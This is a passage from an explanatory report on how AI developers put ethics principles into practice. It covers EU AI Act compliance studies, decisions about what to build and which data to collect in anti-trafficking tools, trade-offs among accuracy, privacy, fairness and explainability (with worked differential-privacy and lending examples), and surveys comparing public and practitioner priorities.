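A law can also settle questions that a guideline leaves open. The AI Act gives the main responsibility to the provider, the company that builds or modifies a system and puts it on the market. Even so, McCormack and colleagues found that their 15 interviewees disagreed about who was accountable, and five were confused about the Act's specific impact. None of the interviewees was a machine learning engineer. Many worked in IT and security, and others in areas such as marketing or customer support, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies organise compliance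 than of how developers build models.

The participants' accounts also provide some of the best support for critics of compliance. Participants expected companies to do the minimum the law required. They said that bonuses could depend on getting a system certified, which gives staff a reason to keep quiet about problems. Some external auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. These complaints were partly about ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and only two of the 15 participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors. But the AI Act also relies heavily on companies' own documentation, so similar incentives could arise.

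Requirements can also produce empty text. Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers what they considered when writing ethics statements for their papers. One replied, "Honestly I lie", and said they always repeated the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. This is only one person's answer.

Deng and colleagues describe more worrying findings from studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, sectors that already had anti-discrimination or privacy laws. Companies responded to these laws by making fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely assigned people with the necessary expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

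Early evidence on the AI Act is consistent with this. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of 15 people who considered the Act highly important. Most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparation and relied mainly on manual checklists. Seven of the 15 respondents (47%) spent less than 10 hours a month on the Act and related legal obligations.

For *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the AI Act rather than interviewing developers. They found few. Developers who did mention the Act mostly claimed to comply or passed responsibility to downstream users, and they tended not to explain how they had complied. A missing reference does not prove that a developer broke the law, since many of the models may fall outside the strictest rules. But downstream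 developers who rely on these models would learn little from a bare claim of compliance.

Some people are trying to make the Act easier to apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools whose makers promise to help developers identify their duties and the safeguards they need. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) offers a 12-item guideline for teams that work in short cycles, with items on roles and responsibilities among others. The researchers tested the guideline with 11 practitioners. Companies need such help because the Act sets out what they must achieve but largely leaves the working process to them. This lets them adapt the rules to their products, but it also causes some of the confusion.

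Whether a form replaces judgement depends partly on its questions. A developer can answer "Have you considered fairness?" with a yes and move on. A form is much harder to complete without thinking if the team must state what gap it found, why it accepted that gap and who approved it. Those answers also give an auditor a record to challenge.

The bank will need that kind of record. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so its developers will have to examine their data for possible bias. But the Act sets no maximum difference between the approval rates of men and women, so the bank will still have to choose one. From December 2027 a regulator will be able to ask for the reasons, and developers will probably take the choice more seriously if they expect someone to read their reasons.

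## Deciding what to build and which data to collect

In the lending example, the bank had already decided to build a model before its developers consulted any guidelines. Most toolkits for responsible AI also assume that this decision has been made, as Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?*, so they offer little help with whether to build a system at all. But early choices limit later ones. For example, a team can't leak photographs it didn't take, and more testing won't fix a system designed to look for the wrong thing.

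### Why projects stop

Chappidi and Singh found 91 AI systems in a public database of AI incidents that organisations had abandoned, and ethical concerns had played a part in 81 of those decisions. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that had continued although the practitioner thought they should have stopped. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17 projects, while development difficulties, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14.

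The contrast probably reflects how projects enter each collection. An incident database records systems that caused public trouble, and 77 of the 91 were already in use when their owners dropped them. The survey covered projects that outsiders had never heard of. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that companies mostly stop AI projects because they cost too much or don't work, and that ethical objections matter more once the public knows about a project. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build. One had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might produce false ones, but the client wanted AI anyway.

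A team can also drop its first idea and build something else. In *Ask before you Build*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) describe setting out to detect trafficking in online escort adverts. After talking to survivor-led organisations, they concluded that false alarms could bring the police to people who sell sex by choice, and that some survivors fear the justice system more than their traffickers. They switched to a tool that helps survivors keep evidence. This spares sex workers the false alarms but gives up whatever chance the detector had of finding victims who cannot come forward. Nair and colleagues present the change as a success for their own method and give no data on whether the new tool helps survivors.

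### How a concern reaches the finished system

Do-Ngoc and Carmel held their 14 interviews between October 2025 and February 2026. The participants worked for companies, charities, universities and an international organisation, and some had policing experience. Almost everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so their disagreements are mostly about how.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four steps between a concern and a finished system: noticing the concern, judging how much it matters, acting on it, and building the result into the system or its rules. In the photograph case, the team noticed that pictures could endanger workers, judged the danger greater than the benefit, had the authority to refuse, and built a tool without pictures. A concern can get lost at any step, and building a system can raise new concerns that send the team back to the first step.

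The risks people noticed depended on what they considered harm. Do-Ngoc and Carmel sort the views they heard into four outlooks, which they call "moral economies", and one person could hold several. People who supported victims or workers saw the main harm as exposing someone or taking away their control over their own information, while investigators saw it as failing to find a victim. One investigator linked visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records to find signs of trafficking. This person replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry", when the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling.

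People who assessed supply chains for companies mostly considered harm to workers once it became a legal, financial or reputational risk to the company. An adviser to charities pointed out that risks to workers and risks to the company only partly overlap. A company can remove forced labour from its supply chain by dropping a supplier, but the workers may remain in the same situation.

The remaining outlook treats a distorted picture of the world as a harm in itself. A researcher at the international organisation warned that a change in recorded cases reflects a change in how many people received assistance, not in how many people traffickers exploited. A developer with this worry will question the labels in a dataset before asking how accurately a model predicts them.

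### Leaving out the photographs

Refusing the photographs protected workers but led to more mix-ups between similar names. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not report which alternatives the team considered. A random code for each worker might have prevented some mix-ups, though a worker could lose it or an employer could find it. The team could also have let each worker choose whether to be photographed, but someone who badly needs help may not feel free to refuse.

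The team kept voice recordings, with restricted access, even though a voice can also identify a person, so it was not following a blanket rule against sensitive data. Presumably it thought the recordings helped the workers more than photographs would have.

A team can add photographs later if mix-ups turn out to be common, but it cannot recall photographs that have leaked. This is a good reason to start without them, as long as someone tracks how often mix-ups happen.

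It also means that someone could reverse the decision by mistake. A partner organisation has since taken over responsibility for the tool, and the team has adapted the questions, languages and assessments for use in other countries. A new developer who sees no field for photographs might assume that the first team forgot it. Recording the options a team rejects and why it rejects them, as Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend, would help here.

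### A chatbot without a memory

A non-profit organisation built a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts and does not collect IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is. A session resets after two hours of inactivity, a button lets the user leave quickly, and contracts limit what data outside suppliers may keep.

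As a result, an abuser who picks up the phone the next day, or a hacker who breaks into the server, should find very little. But a returning user has to start again and perhaps retell something painful. The same group of people gets both the protection and the inconvenience, though not equally. Someone who lives with an abuser gains most, while someone in a safe house with a long legal problem may notice only the inconvenience.

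The two-hour limit is a compromise. A shorter one would give an abuser less time to read the conversation, but it would cut off more users who had to put the phone away when somebody came in. Optional accounts would let people choose, but an abuser could force a user to open one. The team was also considering a "warm handoff" to a human advocate. The advocate would need some of the information the chatbot is designed to delete, so the team was still discussing consent and how to transfer it safely.

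The designers can add accounts or lengthen sessions later, but they cannot recover deleted conversations. They also give up data that could show whether the chatbot helps anyone. The contracts are probably the weakest safeguard because a supplier can break them, whereas it cannot leak data it never received. Another interviewee, who had worked for charities, had a similar worry about staff passing survivors' details to another company by putting questions about them into ChatGPT.

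### Linking data to find victims

A developer of investigative technology at a private company wanted to collect far more data. The developer combined records of internet traffic, advertising industry data and other open and closed sources, and considered strict data protection a hindrance to the cause. The developer justified this by the gravity of crimes such as child trafficking, saying that where exploitation is going on, "they have no right to privacy". It is unclear whether "they" means the traffickers or everyone in the data. This matters because linked records also cover victims, relatives and strangers.

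The possible benefit is enormous, since investigators may have no other way to find an abused child. But the seriousness of the crime determines only how much a success would matter, so the team also needs to know how likely the extra data is to lead to a victim whom a narrower search would have missed.

Published research suggests that trafficking is hard to identify from online adverts. *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online* (Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, 2019) examined 430 job adverts on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad. It found at least one commonly used indicator of labour trafficking in 98.4% of the adverts, so an investigator who set aside those without an indicator would have excluded only seven. *Why we cannot identify human trafficking from online advertisements* (Giommoni, 2024) criticises similar attempts with sex adverts, where supposed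 signs of trafficking also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. Research on machine learning for labour trafficking is scarce. *Online labor trafficking and machine learning* (Pradhan and Shehory, 2026) started with 2,151 records and ended with 21 relevant studies, seven of them included only because their methods might transfer.

These studies do not cover the dark-web sources the developer used, and those sources may be much more informative. Still, someone who wants to link everything should have to show that doing so works.

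False matches harm the people they single out, many of them migrants or sex workers. Victims can suffer too. The interviewee who linked visa and financial records said some are deported before anyone investigates their case.

A researcher who builds tools for police and border agencies also saw the value of linking personal data, but called identifying individuals "a completely different category" of risk. The researcher thought human rights fully justified the resulting limits on investigations. The distinction suggests a possible compromise in which analysts search for patterns without names, such as a recruitment route that produces many complaints, and an independent official approves identification in particular cases. A specific suspicion about a child would then justify a lot of intrusion without exposing everyone in the data to it.

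The investigative developer had safeguards, including spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. These make a match more reliable, but they do not settle whether anyone should have collected the data. Identification is the step that most needs a second opinion, because an agency can delete a database but cannot undo a raid or a deportation.

### Questions to ask before building

These cases suggest an order in which a team could make its early decisions. The list combines lessons from the cases rather than coming from any one study, and nobody has tested it.

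1. What problem should the system solve, and do the people affected agree that this is the problem?
2. What evidence is there that an AI system would solve it, and what could the team do without one?
3. Which data would the system need, and what would go wrong without each item?
4. Whom could each item hurt, how badly, and would the same people get the benefit?
5. Which less intrusive option would achieve most of the benefit?
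6. If the decision turns out to be wrong, what can the team undo, and how would it find out?
7. Who decides, and where will they record the reasons and the rejected options?

Evidence of benefit comes before collecting data because almost any data looks useful to a team already committed to building. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe for *We are not Future-ready*. One complained that companies keep collecting data because they assume "more data is better".

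Developers can involve the people affected in deciding what to build because that question can be answered without technical knowledge. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), a paper on AI in policing, community members could judge whether the technical version of a problem was socially relevant. They also questioned how police collect data about low-income and minority communities, an issue that a developer working from the finished dataset could easily miss. But consultation needs care, because survivors do not all want the same thing, and Nair and colleagues warn that taking part can retraumatise them.

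The question about undoing a decision is based partly on *The Narrowing of Values*, a post by a University of Helsinki research group on how principles become narrower when people act on them. The post recommends asking how reversible the narrowing is and how well it responds to complaints from outsiders. A team that refuses to build something should also expect the idea to return. Chappidi and Singh found many suspended systems that later came back, some in another place and some with one feature removed. Several of their survey respondents expected to revisit an abandoned project when they had more time or staff. Whoever reopens a project will need to know why the first team stopped.

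### Putting off a risk

Even careful teams can weigh a risk badly. A researcher at an international organisation wanted to let others study data on assisted victims without revealing who the victims were. Their unit refused to share this information with law enforcement. For research, it used synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person. The researcher said that nobody could reverse-engineer the records, "at least not currently", and that they would deal with the problem if that changed.

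This plan relies on a later fix, which cannot protect copies that other people already have. Five of the 25 developers in the study by Klymenko and colleagues used reasoning similar to that behind the plan. They said that attacks designed to extract personal data from a model are less urgent because they are rare and hard to carry out.

A task's current difficulty is a poor reason to wait, because the task can quickly become easier. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built AI agents that identify people from pseudonymous online profiles for $1 to $4 per profile, a task that could take a human investigator hours. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, had agents identify people from a few of their film ratings. The agents succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

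Neither team attacked the kind of synthetic data the international organisation used. Well-configured differential privacy should also withstand more capable attackers, so the victims may be safe. If so, the organisation should justify each release with this argument beforehand, rather than rely on a plan to deal with the problem later.

### Leaving it to users or the courts

Other interviewees saw a risk but considered it someone else's responsibility. A software engineer who had built tools for collecting and analysing online data argued that ethics is up to whoever applies a technology, since its creator cannot know how people will use it. The investigative developer left the final decision to the courts, after several layers of validation.

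The engineer has a point, because a police force knows more about its cases than a programmer does. But the programmer decides what the tool collects and what it lets people infer, and the police may not be able to see those choices. Courts are a poor safeguard against false matches, because if the police watch or question someone over a false match and never bring a charge, no judge will examine the match.

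AI developers often pass responsibility for harms along to others. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who consistently acknowledged possible harms but saw addressing them as someone else's job. One engineer, who assembled machine translation demos from existing components, did not think it was his job to deal with bias because he expected the next engineer to know about it and the client to take final responsibility.

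The habit is also older than generative AI. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers who wanted to prevent harm still placed the main responsibility on users. However, one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Developers may find it harder to pass on responsibility for people they can picture. In hindsight, the software engineer from the trafficking study would have looked for a good customer who could keep the tools going.

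### Having no one to ask

Some developers know whose views they need but have no way to get them. One academic was building a prototype that used vessel and administrative data to assess the risk of forced labour at sea. The academic concluded that doing this responsibly would require long contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it, ideally by joining their community or organisation for a while. The fellowship behind the project provided no resources, contacts or mandate for this. The academic lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished.

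An unfinished prototype harms nobody, but a team with a paying customer might have continued without consulting anyone. Charities face similar pressure. The adviser who worked with them said that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the beneficiary. In the maritime case, the funder could have asked at the application stage whom the project would consult and how. The answer would have led either to a budget for fieldwork or to a different project.

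### Institutions or poor implementation

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that the apparent gap between the principles developers support and what they do comes from institutions and professions, which lead people to recognise some issues as ethical problems and overlook others. They disagree with the explanations researchers often give, which are poor implementation, low awareness or weak compliance.

Several of their cases support this. The international organisation's unit could refuse to share data with law enforcement because its mandate was protection. The photograph team had time for fieldwork because it belonged to a research institute. Ruster and Davis (2025) also reject the idea of a gap between principles and practices in *The Gaps that Never Were*, because the two kept changing together in the three startups where they did fieldwork. Ruster's review of the field, *Responsible AI Practices*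 (2025), found that the barriers to responsible AI are systemic, while technical remedies for them are narrow.

However, the two people who disagreed about identifying individuals both make tools for investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the more cautious one was influenced by an academic background and by work in several professional settings. That may be right, but 14 interviews are unlikely to refute a theory that can explain agreement by people's current institution and disagreement by their earlier career. Do-Ngoc and Carmel observed no development work and interviewed no affected people, so they had to rely on the explanations of developers, who may find it easier to blame an employer's priorities than to admit a mistake.

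Some of the failures look like ordinary poor implementation. One interviewee recalled charities that emailed spreadsheets to each other without adequate safeguards because they didn't know how to do better. Small charities cannot afford security specialists, so this failure is institutional in one sense, but by that standard almost any failure is institutional and the claim means little.

One experiment also suggests that better tools help. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise to assess the privacy risks of a proposed product, either an AI meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Half, chosen at random, used a written template, and the other half used a version of the same process with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which version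 had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks identified with the language model averaged 5.09 for relevance, compared with 4.06 for those identified with the template. The experts also rated how well the practitioners' plans dealt with those risks, and the averages were 4.37 with the language model and 3.35 with the template.

Changing the tool therefore improved the assessments even though the participants' employers and professions stayed the same. However, some of the improvement may have come from the language model rather than from better judgement by the participants. The experiment also had no group that worked without the tool, and no participant had to defend a plan to a manager or build the product.

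Do-Ngoc and Carmel are probably right that poor implementation is an incomplete explanation, but they go too far in offering institutions as the alternative explanation. The remedy depends on where in the process a concern gets lost. A tool like Privy might have helped the charities with their spreadsheets, but it would have done little for the academic with the maritime prototype, who already knew what the project was missing.

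## Choosing between accuracy, privacy, fairness and explainability

Ethics guidelines list privacy, fairness and explainability side by side, but when a team chooses and trains a model, improving one of these may weaken another or make the system less accurate.

### Interviews at CSIRO

For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how ethics principles came up in their work. The participants used AI in areas such as genomics, health, robotics and the environment, and 12 led a team or group. The interviews took place between February and April 2021 and had a median length of 37 minutes. The study appeared in a journal in 2023.

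Each participant first received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles. Three interviewers then asked which three or four were most relevant to the participant's work, how each had come up and what the participant had done about it. The researchers counted the interviews in which each principle appeared:

| Principle | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
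| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental well-being | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability (people can challenge a result) | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

The counts partly reflect the kind of work CSIRO does. Many of its projects concern ecosystems or machines, and one participant was unsure how fairness applied to systems that make no decisions about people. Human-centred values came up mainly in projects with Indigenous communities. They may have influenced other projects without anyone mentioning them, since one participant said values are often implicit.

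One participant called the conflict between privacy and usefulness "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". A model usually learns more from detailed data, but such data also reveals more about individuals. Participants were unsure how removing identifying details would affect a model. To avoid the problem, one had deliberately worked on data that raised no privacy concerns, and another asked potential clients about data access at the first meetings, because restrictions could end a project. These approaches protect people's privacy, but they also mean some useful systems never get built.

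Protecting privacy can also make a model better. In genomics, research institutions can train a shared model while each keeps its own data. One participant explained that developers already split the work across machines because it is faster, so protecting privacy took almost no extra work. Another said that data providers share more with a team they trust, which makes the data more representative.

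Participants also gave up some accuracy for explainability. One team had chosen a slightly worse-performing model because its reasoning was easier to convey. At a first meeting about a medical risk score, people wanted to see the risk profiles behind the score, and nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted. But one participant thought people needed explanations only until they knew how often a system worked.

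Fairness sometimes conflicts with reliability. A medical team may have to use data from only one ethnic group to get a model that works, which leaves everyone else without one. Privacy can also conflict with accountability, because finding out who caused a failure may require information that a partner refuses to share.

Some worries did not fit any of the principles. One participant said that everyone has "a comfort line" for uses such as facial recognition or technology with military applications, and that this line had nothing to do with privacy or fairness.

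These accounts come from a single public research agency, and the participants volunteered or were suggested by colleagues. They show which conflicts developers notice, but little about how large those conflicts are. The team that chose the explainable model lost "slightly" in performance, which could mean half a percentage point or five.

### Support from later interviews

More recent interviews in finance suggest that developers often have less choice than those at CSIRO. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) asked 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Ease of understanding then determined whether people would use it.

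Two participants said that European banking regulators do not allow "black box" models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, in decision-making, so a developer who accepts this has no trade-off to make. Another participant described a bank in Asia that used such a model to score customers on data like app logins and cash machine use. The number of its credit card customers grew by 40%. The participant said the bank stayed within its accepted level of risk, but the account does not include how the rejected customers fared.

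Like CSIRO's participants, the finance interviewees valued explanations, but they described problems with them. One bank's business team couldn't understand a standard chart of how much each input contributed to a prediction, so the data scientist had to put the results into words. Some banks now use language models to write these explanations, but one participant warned that a fluent explanation may have little to do with the actual input. Evite and colleagues recruited the interviewees through contacts and mostly in Europe, which probably made compliance more prominent in the interviews.

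Developers still tend to put other goals ahead of fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries. They recognised fairness as a concern but often gave it less priority than delivering all the planned functions on time. At CSIRO, by contrast, fairness was sometimes irrelevant to the project.

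### What privacy costs a small group

Privacy can conflict with accuracy and fairness at the same time. Suppose a health agency publishes the number of people with a disease in each community. If the number rises from 40 to 41 just after a new family arrives, the neighbours may guess that someone in the family has the disease.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any particular published result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so readers can learn very little from the published number about whether any one person is included. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so the protection is weaker.

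One person can change a count by at most one. For such a count, the standard method draws the noise from a distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 divided by epsilon. The size of the group makes no difference:

| Epsilon | Typical noise | Share of a group of 40 | Share of a group of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 35% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.035% |

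At ε = 0.1, a community with 40 patients could easily appear to have 26 or 54, and the agency might send it too few nurses. The same noise would barely change the count for a community with 4,000 patients. Stronger privacy therefore hurts small groups most, and since small groups are often minorities, the choice of epsilon also affects fairness.

The US Census Bureau faced a choice between accuracy and privacy on a large scale when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. *Differential Privacy (DP) for Policy* (2025), from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that some people feared less accurate figures for small towns and minority groups, and for funding decisions that rely on exact counts. Others welcomed the change because the bureau can publish the method without weakening the protection.

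Leaving out the noise would expose members of small groups, who are the easiest to identify. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines on differential privacy, said that small groups may even need more noise. The agency could use a higher epsilon for the small community, but then its members would get weaker protection than everyone else. It could also publish one figure for five years of new cases. For a community with 40 new cases a year, that figure would be 200, and noise of 14 would be only 7% of it, but the agency would notice an outbreak later.

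Howarth told NIST that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness, and that organisations must decide each time they use the method. They can at least use the calculation to see what they are choosing between.

### When the conflict is real

Some apparent conflicts disappear with better design. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) catalogued from the literature ten ways in which accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency affect each other. Some pairs conflict, some support each other, and for others the effect depends on the circumstances. Four of the pairs matter most for the choices discussed here.

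**Accuracy and privacy.** Adding noise during training to protect privacy usually reduces a model's overall accuracy only a little, but the loss can be much greater for under-represented groups. Developers can also avoid pooling data by training on it where its owners keep it. This can even improve accuracy when training time is short, because several computers process more data, but it works less well if the owners' datasets are very different. The conflict between accuracy and privacy is hardest to avoid when a model needs the same details that identify people, such as the symptoms of a very rare disease.

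**Accuracy and fairness.** According to Sanderson and colleagues, recent research indicates that building in fairness never improves overall accuracy and typically reduces it. The loss may be small, as the imaginary lending model from earlier shows. It approved 570 of 1,000 women and 750 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.76. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 30 more women. If 12 of them would repay and 18 would not, the share of correct decisions about women would fall from 91.0% to 90.4%. The change would also break equal opportunity, because the bank would approve 92% of the women who would repay but 90% of the men who would.

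However, better data can improve both fairness and accuracy, so the claim that fairness never helps accuracy seems too strong. The bank had refused 60 women who would have repaid. If it could use rent payment records to identify and approve 30 of them, it would reach the 0.8 ratio and make 94% of its decisions about women correctly. Fairness and accuracy do conflict when the team has to work with the data it already has.

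**Fairness and privacy.** Collecting rent records would take away some of applicants' privacy, and so would collecting the data on sex or race that a team needs to check for unequal treatment. The team can reduce the privacy loss by keeping the data on sex or race separate and using it only for testing, but someone still has to hold it. Adding noise to protect privacy can also make a model less fair, especially to minorities with little data. Specially designed models can limit this effect and achieve approximate fairness, so a team that finds this problem should try another method before accepting it.

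**Accuracy and explainability.** A team can keep its complex model and build a simpler one to explain it. This leaves accuracy unchanged, though the explanation may not match what the complex model did. Such an explanation may be acceptable for film recommendations, but it is a poor basis for telling someone why they didn't get a loan. The team has to choose between accuracy and explainability when people need the true reasons and the complex model is clearly more accurate. Complex models don't always have that advantage, and Evite and colleagues cite research in which some easily understood financial models performed very well. A sensible team would build a simple model first and measure how much accuracy a complex one adds.

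The catalogue describes what can happen but gives little indication of how often. Most of it also covers two qualities at a time, while the health agency's choice of epsilon affected three.

### Ways of settling a conflict

When design cannot remove a conflict, someone has to decide how to resolve it. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to make that decision. In one example, a bank that wants AI to recognise customers when they log in could use their voices alone or their voices and faces together.

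The simplest approach is to let one principle dominate. If the bank puts accuracy first, it collects the faces. This is quick and cheap, but nobody examines how much privacy customers lose or whether a compromise would work. The paper compares this approach to "ethics washing", in which a company makes only a minimal effort to address an ethical problem.

A second approach starts from a possible failure, such as an impostor getting into an account. The team estimates how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do. It then decides how far it may infringe a principle to reduce that risk, and adds safeguards to limit the resulting harm. In this example, it might collect customers' face data and protect it with extra security. But the team may overlook a failure or misjudge its probability, and safeguards may not be enough, since customers can't change their faces if the data leaks.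 Teams also tend to use this approach late in the design, when ethics can become an add-on.

A third approach comes from requirements engineering, the practice of working out what a system must do before building it. The team draws a diagram linking each possible model and type of data to the principles it helps or harms. In the example, a neural network increases accuracy by 5% but is harder to explain than an older statistical model. Adding faces to voices increases accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. The diagram lets the team see all its options before it commits to one. But it soon becomes hard to read as options and principles are added, and the bank cannot use it to decide whether 10% more accuracy is worth the loss of privacy.

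The team could instead score the options. It rates each one on every quality it cares about, multiplies the ratings by weights that add up to one, and picks the highest total. With invented ratings between 0 and 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Option | Accuracy | Privacy | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
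| Voice and face | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Voice alone scores highest with equal weights, but voice and face together score highest if accuracy counts for more than 62.5% of the total. A manager who wants to use face data could therefore choose weights that favour it. Some qualities are also very hard to express as a number. The method is still useful if the team reports the accuracy weight at which the result changes, because a critic can then ask why accuracy should count for that much.

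The fifth approach, principlism, comes from medical ethics. The team first works out what each principle means for the case at hand. It may then override a principle only under six conditions:

1. There is a stronger justification for the principle it favours.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The team infringes the principle as little as possible.
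5. It keeps the negative effects to a minimum.
6. It treats everyone affected impartially.

The third condition could stop the bank from collecting facial data, because a one-time code might keep impostors out just as well. But two careful teams can meet the conditions and still disagree, since one might seek the greatest total benefit while the other gives priority to the people who are worst off. Medicine also has shared goals, a long professional tradition and ways of holding doctors to account, which AI development largely lacks.

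Sanderson and colleagues think no single approach suits every organisation, so they combine the approaches in a three-step framework. A team looks for possible conflicts at the start, sets priorities or weights using one or more of the approaches, and then records and justifies its decision. Sanderson and colleagues report no trial of the framework. The second step is probably the weakest, since the team still has to choose the weights, though others could at least see from the record who chose them and why.

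### Whose priorities should count

Developers may weigh these qualities differently from the people their systems affect. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey responses from 516 of 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 140 of 175 AI practitioners. The rest were excluded because they failed more than one attention check. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so that group may not be typical of the profession.

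Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also tended to rate values as less important when they considered a particular system, such as one that screens loan applicants.

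The researchers then described conflicts between two values and asked which one developers should put first:

| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Privacy or performance | Most people in all groups chose privacy |
| Privacy or fairness | Most people in all groups chose privacy |
| Safety or autonomy | All groups favoured safety |
| Safety or transparency | All groups favoured safety |
| Performance or fairness | The public was split almost evenly, and practitioners leaned more towards fairness |

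When performance conflicted with fairness, participants favoured performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, but fairness for lending and advertising. Liberal participants were more likely to favour fairness, and 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, the remaining gap between practitioners and the public on this conflict was not statistically significant. The practitioners' politics may therefore explain their preference for fairness better than their profession does.

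The questions did not say how much of one value people would have to give up for another. A person might accept a 1% loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness but refuse a 20% loss. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* by offering 777 US adults four graded options. At one extreme, a hiring system strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct. At the other, it did not favour them but gave a "highly incorrect" estimate of a person's chances.

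With these options, large majorities put accuracy ahead of fairness: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for health insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. The wording probably explains much of the apparent reversal from the earlier result for lending. Favouring brunettes sounds almost harmless compared with racial discrimination, and few people would want a system whose answers are highly incorrect.

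The general preference for privacy over fairness did not hold in every field either. Bosri and colleagues asked participants to choose between preventing bias and preventing an employee from finding out whose data had trained the system. Most put fairness first for hiring (76%) and prison sentences (63%), but privacy first for mortgages (60%). A team should therefore be wary of applying a ranking from one field to another.

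Experts and the public also seem to see risk differently in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a use of AI overall. Their technical knowledge does not make them better judges of how much harm is acceptable. Asking a chatbot about the public's priorities is no substitute for asking the public, because the language models tested for *Are We Aligned?* (2025) ranked values more like practitioners than like the US public.

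Jakesch and colleagues warn that a survey can establish what people prefer, but not what developers ought to do. This matters most for fairness, because a majority can choose to accept a bias that harms only a minority. The 75% who put accuracy first for mortgages were not accepting a bias against themselves in particular. If everyone's preferences counted equally, the people the bias harms would have very little influence.

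Dividing the decision would make more sense. Developers are best placed to measure how much accuracy they would lose by improving privacy or fairness. The people affected can say which loss would hurt them more, and the views of those who stand to lose most should count for more. Someone with authority then has to decide within the law, since popular support cannot make illegal discrimination acceptable. Sanderson and colleagues also concluded from the CSIRO interviews that designers and developers should not make such decisions alone.

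Developers will sometimes have good reasons to depart from what most people want. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could ask developers to justify such a choice. For example, a health agency could probably justify publishing figures with weaker privacy protection so that a small community got enough nurses, especially if it had asked the community first.

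## Setting the balance between false alarms and missed cases

Many models give each case a score. After training, the team has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for instance by referring a patient to a specialist or blocking a request to a chatbot. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but causes more false alarms, in which the system flags something harmless.

### From costs to a threshold

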